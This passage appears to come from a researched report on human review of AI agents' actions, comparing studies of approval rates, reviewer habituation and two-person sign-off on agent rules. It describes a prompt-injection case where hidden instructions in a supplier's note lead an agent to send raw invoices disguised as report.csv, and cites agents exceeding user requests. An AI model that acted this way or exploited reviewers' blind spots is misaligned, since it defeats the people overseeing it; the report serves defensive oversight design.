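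Three other tests used very different mixtures of good and bad requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The third, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, deserves less weight because it is based on a timed browser game.

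| Test | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests approved | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 86% | Not given |
| Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, ordinary request | 50% | 55% | 16 seconds |
| Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, request with linked history | 50% | 24% | 33 seconds |
| Yan, person decides every action | 39% | 40% | About 8 seconds |
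| scalex.dev's game | About 34% | About 33% | Not given |

Anthropic's testers, who saw only one bad request each, did much worse than anyone else. The tests differ in too many ways to prove that the rarity of bad requests was the cause, but it plausibly was. If so, people will also do badly in ordinary work, where dangerous requests are rare.

Reviewers may also relax over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people didn't rise over the same period. Yu and colleagues suspect habit, but they can't rule out that the agents' code had improved.

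Programmers' own accounts fit this pattern. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 practitioners, and fewer than half said they read requests carefully. About a third had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking.

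### A better-informed reviewer or a second one

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues wanted to know whether reviewers fail because of what they see. In one of their scenarios, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the file name looks ordinary, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoices, which the user had not allowed the agent to send.

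Volunteers who saw only an ordinary request approved 55% of the unsafe actions. They approved 32.5% when they had the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps, and 24.2% when a display linked the relevant steps to the request. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance.

By a rough calculation from these figures, two people who each saw the ordinary request and decided independently would both approve about 30% (0.55²) of the unsafe actions and about 84% of the legitimate ones. One person with the linked history approved fewer unsafe actions (24%) and slightly more legitimate ones (86%), and took about as long as the two would have taken combined. Real pairs would probably do worse than this calculation suggests, because both people would miss the same hidden facts. A company that can afford only one improvement should therefore give its reviewer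 better information before hiring a second reviewer.

In Anthropic's study, the company's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and human testers stopped only six of the 116 that it let through. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that its product beats manual review, and the testers weren't protecting their own work, so people with more at stake might have caught more. The company has since made automated review the default for many users, but it still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

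### Signing the rules or approving each action

A company can require two people to sign off on every change to an agent's rules, which include its instructions, its permissions and the model it runs on. Or it can have one person approve each action before the agent takes it.

The two designs protect against different dangers. Requiring two signatures would have stopped the bank's administrator from rewriting her ten agents, but it wouldn't stop an agent from making a mistake within rules that both signers had approved. A person who approves each action might catch that mistake. But the administrator could bypass this person by changing the rules so that the agents no longer needed approval.

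Reviewing every request an agent makes takes far more work than reviewing changes to the agents' rules. If a company's agents make 10,000 requests a day, a person who spends 16 seconds on each needs about 44 hours to review one day's requests. If the company changes its agents' rules five times a week, and two people each spend an hour on every change, the total is ten hours a week. The signers have time to read each change, and they see too few for approval to become a reflex.

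There is some indirect evidence that people take broader decisions more seriously. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. But they may often reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they see a danger.

Signing rules helps only if the rules decide cases in advance. Yan had another group of participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action before the simulated day began. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which left most of the decisions for later. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions that came back to them. Overall, they blocked fewer excessive actions than people who had set no rules. This suggests that signers should decide what an agent may never do, and not leave every hard case to whoever is on duty. The result doesn't show how two trained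 signers would do, because these participants each wrote their own rules in a few minutes.

The system also needs to keep one person from supplying both signatures, much as the distance between the launch keys keeps one person from turning both. Each signer could keep a digital key on a separate device, and the software could block any agent whose rules lacked both signatures. No administrator should be able to reset both keys or switch off the program that checks them. To avoid delay in an emergency, the company could let either signer tighten the rules alone and require both only to loosen them.

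Who employs the signers matters too. If the chief executive can dismiss both and appoint replacements the same day, requiring their consent may add little protection. The bank could give one key to an outside auditor, who would have less to lose by refusing. An outsider will probably be slower and know less about the system, so using one makes most sense for changes that are rare and could give someone lasting control.

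| Decision | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Reading project files, running tests, paying small invoices that match an order | Fixed rules or an automated reviewer |
| Sending an unusually large payment, deleting a backup | One person who sees the relevant history |
| Changing an agent's instructions, permissions or model | Two people |
| Switching off a reviewer or its logs, retraining every agent at once | Two people, one from outside the company |

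Some actions, such as sending a copy of a powerful model outside the company, are dangerous enough to need two people's approval. One person's approval is a weak safeguard against a mistake that nobody can undo, and an insider who could approve the action alone could abuse that power. If such requests are rare, both people can spend an hour on each and write down their decisions before they discuss it.
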